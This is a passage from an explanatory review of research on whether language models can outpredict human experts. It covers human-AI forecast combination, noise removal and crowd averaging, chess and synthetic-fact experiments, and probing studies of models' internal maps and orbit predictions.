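This formula is for ordinary correlations, but it should be approximately right for rank correlations. The reported 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between Gemini's ranking and the investor's. An equally accurate investor whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.2 with Gemini's would have raised the combined score to 0.77, even with equal weights.

Even the best weighting of these two forecasts would have given the investor only about 4% of the weight and left the correlation with the outcome at 0.74. A second forecast adds information when its correlation with the outcome (r₂) differs from r₁ × r₁₂, the first forecast's correlation with the outcome times the correlation between the two forecasts. Here that product is 0.74 × 0.58 = 0.43, and the investor's correlation of 0.45 is only slightly higher. So the investor seems to have known little about the outcome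 that was not already in Gemini's ranking.

But the investors only gave a ranking from 1 to 30 and could not say how sure they were. The formula therefore could not give more weight to the judgements they were surest of, and that weighting is what made the neuroscientists useful. The investors also read the same anonymous summaries as the models, whereas in practice an investor might meet the founders or know a supplier. Csaszar and colleagues accept that people may help more when they have richer information. Their warning applies best when everyone reads the same text and a person gets an equal or final say.

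The managers did surprisingly well on one measure. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. However, two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the actual top five's total, so the result mostly depends on whether a forecaster picked both. This makes it weak evidence that the managers were good at recognising exceptional products.

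### People who consult a model

In both of those studies, a formula combined judgements that people and models had made separately. More often, a person reads the model's answer and decides how much to trust it. Lippert and colleagues tested this in their second study, with 223 people, mostly students, who forecast the same 24 effects of anger at work that GPT-4 had forecast alone. They had 25 minutes to make their own forecasts and 25 more to revise them. About half could question a GPT-4 chatbot, and the others could search the web but not use AI. These are the average squared errors, where lower is better:

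| | Median person, before | Median person, after | Pooled forecast, before | Pooled forecast, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| With web search | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The improvement in individual forecasts was statistically significant with the chatbot but not with web search. But the difference between the two improvements was not significant, so some of the gain may have come from having another 25 minutes to think.

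GPT-4 alone forecast much more accurately than people with access to the chatbot. Lippert and colleagues report a median error of 0.09 for GPT-4's single forecasts. The chatbot helped people, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and GPT-4, even though they could have asked for its forecasts and copied them. They either didn't ask for the forecasts or didn't give them enough weight.

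In a larger experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. Those with a stronger assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped. This is good evidence that an assistant can improve human forecasts, but this experiment also did not compare people with the assistant working alone.

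Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did include the models' own forecasts. This pilot study used 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On a Brier scale multiplied by 100, people working without AI scored 14.7, four models alone averaged 5.5, and the market scored 3.5. Ming sorted the 42 people who worked with a model by how they used it:

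- The 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 10.4.
- The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than always answering 50%.
- The nine who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8.

Together, the 42 averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without AI and far worse than the models. The last nine did better than any of the four models alone. But Ming identified the groups after the fact, and participants worked in teams of three, so those nine could come from as few as three teams. Ming plans a larger study that assigns ways of working with the model where possible, which would show whether the method makes people more accurate.

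Consulting the same model could also make people's mistakes more alike, which weakens the benefit of pooling their predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but made the crowd less accurate. In the study by Lippert and colleagues, however, the chatbot group's pooled error fell by more than a third.

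### Working with forecasting agents

Forecasting agents do their own research, so a person can add less to their predictions than to a chatbot's. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), de Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, and says it is still unclear how much human supervision the agents need. An agent from Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could do. But agents still can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make.

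Professional forecasters and bots nearly tied on Metaculus, which makes combining their forecasts promising. On a logarithmic score, the average of two probabilities always does at least as well as the midpoint between their scores. If one team gives the actual outcome 50% and the other gives it 70%, their average of 60% scores 1.4 points above that midpoint. The spread of the spring 2026 scores suggests that a simple average of the two teams' forecasts would have finished about 0.2 points behind the Pros, while the bots alone finished 1.25 points behind. On this rough estimate, the combination would have beaten the bots by about a point but would not have improved on the Pros. Metaculus does not seem to have scored such a mixed team.

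### What the models may be missing

If a less accurate person improves a model's choices, that person's answers must contain information that the model's answer and confidence do not. The model may still have the relevant knowledge. Perplexity is a crude way to get an answer out of a model, so the person's answers may only be correcting errors in that measurement. The neuroscientists may also have noticed mistakes in GPT-4's editing.

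A more interesting explanation would be that experts have experience nobody writes down. A neuroscientist may know from failed experiments that a method rarely works, and such failures seldom reach the journals that models train on. Experts may also be better than models at judging which of their own predictions to trust, as they were in *SciPredict*. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the gain from adding an expert with the gain from adding a second model that is no more accurate than the expert. If the expert helped more, the extra gain would have to come from something the second model could not supply, and the expert's reasons for each correction might show what it was.

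## How can a model trained on human text exceed the people who wrote it?

A model that draws its answers at random from an even mixture of human answers scores only the average of the people it imitates, so a model that beats the best of them must be doing something else. There are several possible explanations, and some require much less understanding than others. A formula that copies one clinician's habits can beat that clinician just by applying them more consistently. At the other extreme, a model might predict a result that none of the people who wrote its training text knew, because it has learned how such results come about.

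### Removing noise from one expert

A clinician who rates the same patient's test results twice often gives two different ratings because of tiredness, boredom or distraction. These differences contain no information about the patient, so removing them should make the ratings more accurate.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. They read the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on a personality questionnaire with 11 scales, and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds them up, choosing the weights that best matched that psychologist's ratings. The fitting did not use the diagnoses, so the formula could reflect only the psychologist's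 own rating habits.

Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. The typical correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for a psychologist and 0.31 for a formula. The gain was small, but it held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, they outperformed the psychologists just as often. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

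An equation in Goldberg's paper shows where the gain comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

formula's accuracy = G × E

E is the accuracy of the best possible formula of this kind (0.46). G is how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with the best one (0.68 on average), and S is how closely the psychologist's formula reproduces their ratings (0.77). C is the correlation between what the psychologist's formula misses in the ratings and what the best formula misses in the diagnoses (0.08). The accuracy of the psychologist's formula is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency reduces the psychologist's own accuracy to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24. Insights that the formula cannot express add back about 0.05, which is less than the 0.07 lost to inconsistency.

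Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives good reason to doubt that the formula had captured what made each psychologist skilled. Dawes and a colleague built formulas with random weights, keeping only whether each score should raise or lower the prediction. These did about as well as the formulas copied from experts, or better, and giving every score the same weight did better still. The table shows average correlations with the real outcome.

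| What judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the coded features did. The doctors were still necessary, because nobody else could have coded the biopsies. A language model can learn what to look for from the literature, which is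 full of statements about which variables matter and in which direction.

Goldberg's formulas predict an average rating, so random variation averages out. A language model learns the whole spread of answers, including the mistakes, so it does not remove noise automatically. Suppose an expert gives the right answer 70% of the time and each of three wrong answers 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly is also right 70% of the time if it samples its answers from them, but it is right every time if it always gives the most probable answer.

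Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, each probability p becomes

p′ = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the possible answers)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the right answer in the example rises from 70% to 0.49/0.52 = 94%, and at 0.25 it reaches 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can always beat a single expert in this way if the expert's mistakes are uniformly random. If the expert gives a particular wrong answer to some question more often than the right one, a low temperature makes the model repeat that mistake every time.

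### Averaging many people

Combining several people's judgements removes more than random slips, because it also cancels opposite biases. For numerical estimates, an exact identity gives the size of the benefit:

(crowd's estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − average of (each estimate − crowd's estimate)²

The crowd's estimate is the mean of the individual estimates. Its squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 140, and the true value is 100. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The mean guess is 110, and the guesses differ from it by −30, 0 and 30, so the diversity is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The crowd's squared error is therefore 700 − 600 = 100, which matches the square of the mean guess's error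 of 10.

The identity holds for any set of guesses, so the crowd can never do worse than its average member, but it doesn't always beat its best member. Here the person who guessed 110 did as well as the crowd. The averaged ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, above the typical psychologist's 0.28 but below the best one's 0.39. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings did not improve the correlation further, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

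Averaging doesn't remove an error that people share. If the three people had each guessed 50 higher, at 130, 160 and 190, the diversity would still be 600, but the average individual error would be 4,200 and the crowd's error 3,600. Suppose individual errors have a variance of 400. If the errors are independent, the average of ten people's guesses has an error variance of 40. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 148, and adding more people can't bring it below 120. Similarly, training a model on more of a field's papers helps cancel the quirks of individual laboratories, but not an assumption that all the laboratories share.

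A language model's most probable answer is also closer to a vote than to an average. A vote works for a question like whether activity rises or falls, but if three people answer 80, 110 and 140, no answer gets the most votes. To benefit from the identity, someone has to draw many answers from the model and average them, as Lippert and colleagues did with 50 forecasts from GPT-4.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert. If three experts with fixed opinions and independent errors are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of questions with two possible answers, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time. With nine such experts, three at each level, the vote is right about 90% of the time. The benefit of voting therefore depends on having many sources that make different mistakes.

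### Selecting and recombining

Chess players have ratings, which makes it easy to test whether a model can beat everyone it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. They did not give the models the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess program.

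At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by chess players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on, as the theorem predicts. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, and most of that gain came from a small share of positions with much larger increases. This makes sense if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders, because most players at that level avoid any particular blunder, so a model that follows the majority rarely makes one.

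The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. The stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel. They write that a player rated 1,000 may be like a noisy 1,500 player, but a 1,500 player is not like a noisy 2,000 player. This explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. The model is also small and plays without seeing the board, which may itself limit it to about 1,500.

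The chess models also needed some ability to generalise. After about 15 moves, nearly every position is new, so the model has no earlier moves from it to count and has to recognise similar earlier positions. But Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources, which they call denoising, selection and generalisation. Each requires the training data to meet a different condition. To test all three, they invented a world of fictional people, places and facts and had simulated experts write about it, so nothing in the models' earlier training could help.

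#### Denoising

Denoising is the majority vote from the chess experiment. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. For any given fact, the right answer was the most common one because about 20 experts agreed on it, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong answers. If there were 50 possible wrong answers, each would get fewer than two votes on average. The result depends on the experts' errors being independent, which is a generous assumption about people.

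#### Selection

Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 70% on an even mixture of the two. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the cryptography text, a model that imitates both scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The model beats both even at a temperature of 1 because expertise affects who answers, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

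Selection can also overcome a shared misconception, if the people who know better write enough. Suppose 5% of people know the right answer and the other 95% share the same wrong one. A majority vote would give the wrong answer. But if each person in the 5% writes 30 times as much on the subject as each of the others, 61% of the text gives the right answer, so the most probable answer is correct.

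Each expert in the experiment knew as little as 1% of all the facts, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

#### Generalisation

Generalisation is the only one of the three that applies when nobody knew the answer. One expert might know which company employs Ana, and another might know which city that company has its head office in. Neither can say where Ana's employer has its head office, but a model trained on both facts could. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model (Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters) on all the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts that single experts did know. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the questions that required combining facts from different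 experts. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common city, would have scored 20%.

When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Writing down the name of the company turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. So a model can have all the information needed for an answer and still fail to combine it in one step. This may partly explain why models trained to reason at length do better at some kinds of forecasting.

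The taxonomy helps narrow down what could have happened on BrainBench. Nobody had written answers to the test questions when the models trained, so the models can't have taken a vote among existing answers or found the person who knew. They could have applied the same two processes to older findings, though. Twenty noisy studies of a brain region may together show what the region does more clearly than any one of them, but the model still has to generalise from these studies to the new experiment. Abreu and colleagues leave out a further possibility, which they call skill discovery, so their experiments offer no evidence about abilities whose components none of the experts had.

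### Reading more than anyone can

Luo and colleagues attribute their models' success largely to breadth, since the models learned from more scientific papers than a person could read in a lifetime. A rough calculation supports this. They trained BrainGPT on neuroscience papers from only 100 journals, which came to 1.3 billion tokens, or about a billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and most people would forget much of what they read in the early years.

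Breadth matters most when the evidence is spread thinly over several subfields. Suppose five lines of research each point weakly to the same result, and each alone would be right 60% of the time. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Someone who knows two of them has odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, while someone who knows all five has odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Combining them requires no theory of how they are connected. Dawes found that people are bad at combining many weak clues, so a model may have an advantage even over an expert who has read the same papers.

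The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Models and neuroscientists had trouble with different abstracts on BrainBench. This could be because the models use clues from papers the experts had not read, but many other differences could also explain it. The small GPT-2 models that Luo, Sun and Love trained are more informative, because they matched or beat the average expert after training on a wide range of text from neuroscience alone. The main models scored even higher, but they were also much larger and trained on a broader range of text, so we can't tell how much the broader training helped.

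### Predicting what the world did

Much of the training text records things that people did not decide, such as the results of experiments, whereas the mechanisms so far treat it as a collection of human opinions. This point is the strongest part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes the same point with chess. Many of the games on the internet are between chess programs that no person can beat. Predicting their moves well takes superhuman chess ability, even though a human may have posted them.

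Yudkowsky adds that even ordinary writing can be harder to predict than to produce. An author may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. The model also has to know something about the author to anticipate mistakes that the author can make without any effort.

That last example also shows a limit. The best prediction is the truth when an event in the world determines the next word, but when a person's belief determines it, the best prediction is that belief, even if the model contains enough information to correct it. A model that has learned to expect a common mistake will therefore tend to repeat it when it continues ordinary text. Scientific papers fall between these cases, because the data limit what authors can report, but authors choose what to publish and how to interpret it.

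People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, the task the models are trained on. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* tested 60 people, who made 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages and saw the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

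This result rules out the simplest ceiling, that a model can predict text only as well as a person can. It is weaker evidence about expertise. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so people may have done worse partly because the word fragments were unfamiliar. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may also win because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor of the next token can still be poor at planning. The players could all write more coherently than the smaller models that beat them, since a writer needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to estimate the probability of every alternative.

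#### How much does training reward this?

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that limited data and capacity restrict what a model learns. Training favours whatever most easily reduces prediction error, and predicting an experiment's result is a small part of the task. Suppose a model goes from guessing at random whether a result was an increase or a decrease to being right 80% of the time, and assigns 80% probability to its answer. Its expected loss on that word falls by 0.19 nats, from 0.69 to 0.50. A paper of 5,000 tokens offers thousands of other chances to reduce the loss by as much, many of them through learning grammar, standard phrases and the names of common methods.

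It probably also matters whether partial knowledge improves a model's predictions. Factoring a large number is nearly all or nothing, so a model that has made a little progress towards it predicts the factors no better than before, and training doesn't encourage further progress. But a model that learns one fact about a brain region can predict many results slightly better, and a second fact helps a little more. We should therefore expect superhuman prediction to come earlier in fields with many weak regularities than in tasks that depend on one difficult calculation.

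### Which wins come from next-token prediction alone?

One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers now train models in so many other ways. Most current systems do combine several kinds of training, which makes it more important to distinguish the sources of an advantage. A win by a system with several kinds of training and tools is weak evidence about the contribution of any one of them.

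Reinforcement learning differs most from imitation because it rewards a model for its results, so the model can learn from outcomes as well as from what people wrote. Suppose 30% of the answers to a kind of question in the training text are right, and the other 70% all make the same mistake. A model that samples answers in those proportions is right 30% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always repeats the mistake. If developers reward correct answers, the model can learn to be right nearly every time, since it already gives the right answer often enough to be rewarded. Tuning on human ratings has less potential, because raters who share the mistake would reward it.

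Search gives a model facts from after its training cutoff. Ensembles combine the answers of several models, which can cancel some of the errors the models don't share, in addition to any averaging inside each model. A forecasting agent typically uses both search and ensembles, along with models trained to reason.

The main comparisons sort as follows:

| Comparison | What the system had besides next-token training | Result against people |
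|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 models trained only on neuroscience | Nothing | Matched or beat individual experts |
| Base models on BrainBench | Nothing | Beat individual experts |
| GPT-4 on survey experiments | Tuning for conversation, averaging over simulated people | Similar to pooled forecasts |
| GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, 2025 | Tuning for conversation, market prices for some questions | Worse than superforecasters |
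| GPT-4.1 on AI research ideas | Tuning on 6,000 past outcomes, search | Beat a panel of experts on 45 pairs |
| Forecasting agents, 2026 | Reasoning, search, several models | About level with the best forecasters |
| o3 at GeoGuessr | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, training on images | Beat one strong player over five rounds |

BrainBench is the clearest case of next-token prediction outperforming experts, because the base models had no tuning, search or written reasoning. The scoring rule did help them in one respect. It chose the version with the lower perplexity, which is similar to answering at a temperature of zero, so the theorem about random answers does not apply. But the rule did not use the right answers, so the information behind the scores must have come from the models.

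The forecasting results are much weaker evidence for it. GPT-4.5 is the closest case, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length and it had no access to news, but it lost to the superforecasters. The systems that matched the superforecasters in 2026 had newer models as well as search and pooling, and their developers have not published a comparison showing how much of the improvement came from each. For AI research ideas, the extra training seems to have been decisive, since GPT-4.1 did far better after tuning on past outcomes than with search alone. Next-token training had probably given the model much of the relevant knowledge, but it needed feedback from real results to predict reliably.

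## Do the models learn underlying structure or combine surface patterns?

Averaging, wide reading and feedback from real results can all make a model more accurate than its sources. But none of these shows whether the model has learned latent structure (the regularities behind the data) or only combines associations found in text.

Accuracy on ordinary questions can't show whether a model has learned underlying structure or is combining surface patterns, so researchers have looked for tests that can. Most of these tests use maps, games and orbits, where we know the true structure exactly. Very few use the questions on which models competed with experts, so the results apply to neuroscience or elections mainly by analogy.

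### Maps inside language models

At each layer, a language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 2 70B, the largest in a family of models from Meta, has 8,192 of them per layer for each token. A linear probe is a simple formula for estimating some quantity from that list, for example the latitude of a city whose name the model has just processed:

predicted latitude = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

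The a's are the activations. Without changing the language model, researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit places whose latitude they know, then test the formula on other places.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to the activations that Llama 2 models produced for about 40,000 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea". They also fitted probes for places in the United States and New York, and for three kinds of date. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a probe accounts for on names not used in the fitting. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

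| What the probe estimated | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These maps are rough. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an R² of 0.91 means a typical error of 6 degrees, or about 670 km. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, did hardly any better, which suggests that the models store the information in a fairly simple form. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later applied a curve-fitting method to Llama 2 7B and found that release dates and American locations lie along curved shapes in the activations, so a single straight line for time is a simplification.

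A probe might also create the map that it seems to find. A model could have separate features for "in France", "in Peru" and so on, but no information about where those countries are. A probe could still put every city roughly in the right place by multiplying each feature by the country's average latitude, which would come from the researchers' labels and not from the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by fitting probes with whole countries left out. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted location was. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 7% to 16% when the target's country was left out. Guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence for a real map, because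 features for larger regions could produce the same result.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. A heating company's table of average January temperatures would let us estimate each town's latitude, although the company never uses latitude. To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with one neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. The predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book.

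So the model does use this neuron to complete a date, but this doesn't show that it uses anything similar to forecast an election. A map of where things are is also much less than a causal model.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn something its training data only implies. They gave Paris, Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. One distance puts a city somewhere on a circle, and several circles cross at a single point. The known places were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not succeed by copying the location of a near neighbour.

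When asked which city "City 50337" stood for, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time. It gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. No training document had linked City 50337 to a country or a dish, so direct association between those words cannot explain the answers. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, so the inference probably took place during training, not while the model was answering.

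The same approach had mixed success on other tasks:

- After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could write the definitions of most simple functions, such as x + 14, and work backwards from output to input. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.
- When two unnamed functions had produced the data, GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than guessing would, but performed poorly overall.
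- One task involved coins that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish them with 90% confidence. The models did not state the biases accurately, but their probabilities revealed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

The coin result suggests that models can learn latent structure by aggregating patterns. A coin's bias is a hidden quantity that produces the data, and a model can learn it only by combining many flips, each of which is almost uninformative alone.

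These experiments are good evidence that a model can work out which familiar thing fits scattered clues. GPT-3.5 already had a lot of information about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. That is easier than discovering a mechanism nobody has described. It may be all that BrainBench requires, though, since many new results in neuroscience are new examples of known mechanisms. The training was also unusually favourable because every document was relevant, whereas in ordinary text the clues would be scattered among millions of unrelated pages.

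### Taxi routes and an impossible map

A program can look competent while storing nothing about its task if most possible answers are acceptable. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

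In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with variations that imitate traffic, and one on random walks. None received a map. All three chose a legal next turn nearly every time, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips.

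Vafa and colleagues then checked whether a model treats two routes to the same corner as equivalent. If the trips also have the same destination, every continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. A model with a perfect map would score 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations, and some would have to pass over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

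Detours had the most practical effect. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of trips it completed legally fell from 99% to 69%. Yet a linear probe could identify the taxi's current corner from this model's activations 91% of the time. So a successful probe doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a small change to its task.

#### A good map, badly read

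Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and concluded instead that its map was accurate and that the model used it. They averaged the activations for each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new trips. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to replace the taxi's current intersection with another one near the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in more than half of the trials.

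The model made errors because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their signals overlap. On an unusual trip, the signal for the correct intersection can become so weak that the signal for a wrong one overrides it, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The trips behind the impossible map were unusually long, typically 32 moves from start to destination, compared with nine in training. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for equivalent routes from 0.52 to 0.69.

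This is a convincing reply for the random-walk model, but it doesn't rescue the other two:

| Training routes | Score for equivalent routes (Vafa and colleagues) | Legal trips when 10% of turns are random | Intersections identified reliably (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with traffic variations | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

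This is probably because random walks include turns that a driver heading somewhere wouldn't take, so they show how the streets connect everywhere. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Scientific papers may be more like the shortest routes, because researchers mostly run experiments they expect to work. If so, a model could become good at predicting typical experiments without learning much about what would happen in unusual ones.

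Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 for consistency. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current reasoning model could list all six arrangements, so newer models may not fail in this particular way.

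### Orbits with and without Newton's law

The first section mentioned a transformer that predicted orbits accurately but gave nonsensical forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the paper that introduced it, tested it by giving it a small sample of true forces and having it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples. The formula that best matched its predictions was different in each of five sets of simulated solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. A simple method that had the true masses and positions led to the right law every time, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

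The researchers tried a smaller version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without being told that these values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can presumably all state Newton's law, so a model that can state a law won't necessarily apply it to unlabelled data. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and newer models might do better.

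In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the orbit model's failure to its design. The model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated to each other. They trained new transformers on plain numbers instead, adding noise to make the models robust. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

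With 100 positions, probes could estimate the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force came out almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. A standard approximation for short time steps suggests why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given two positions from an orbit can continue in a straight line, but to predict how the path bends, it has to work out the acceleration due to gravity. A hundred positions trace enough of the ellipse that the model can continue the curve without calculating any force.

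The model given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour a model that fits Kepler's ellipses over one that computes Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian model by choosing a restriction they knew suited the physics, which a scientist studying an unknown system could not do. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it shows what information the models contain but not whether they use it.

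Kepler's ellipse is still more than a surface pattern, because it summarises a whole orbit in a few numbers and applies to planets outside the model's training data. But it no longer predicts a spacecraft's path once the engine fires, whereas Newton's law still works.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

Researchers can't compare an election forecast with a known law, but they can check whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability. One rule is

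P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A)

If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, and a 60% chance that unemployment will fall if it does, they have to give a 30% chance that both will happen. If they say 20%, their forecasts are inconsistent, whatever happens later.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the size of such a mistake by how much a rival could be sure to gain from it, which is zero when the forecasts are consistent. In this example, a rival who answers 46%, 53% and 25% beats the forecaster's total logarithmic score by about 0.013 in every possible outcome. If the bank doesn't cut rates, the conditional question is void, but the other two still produce the gain.

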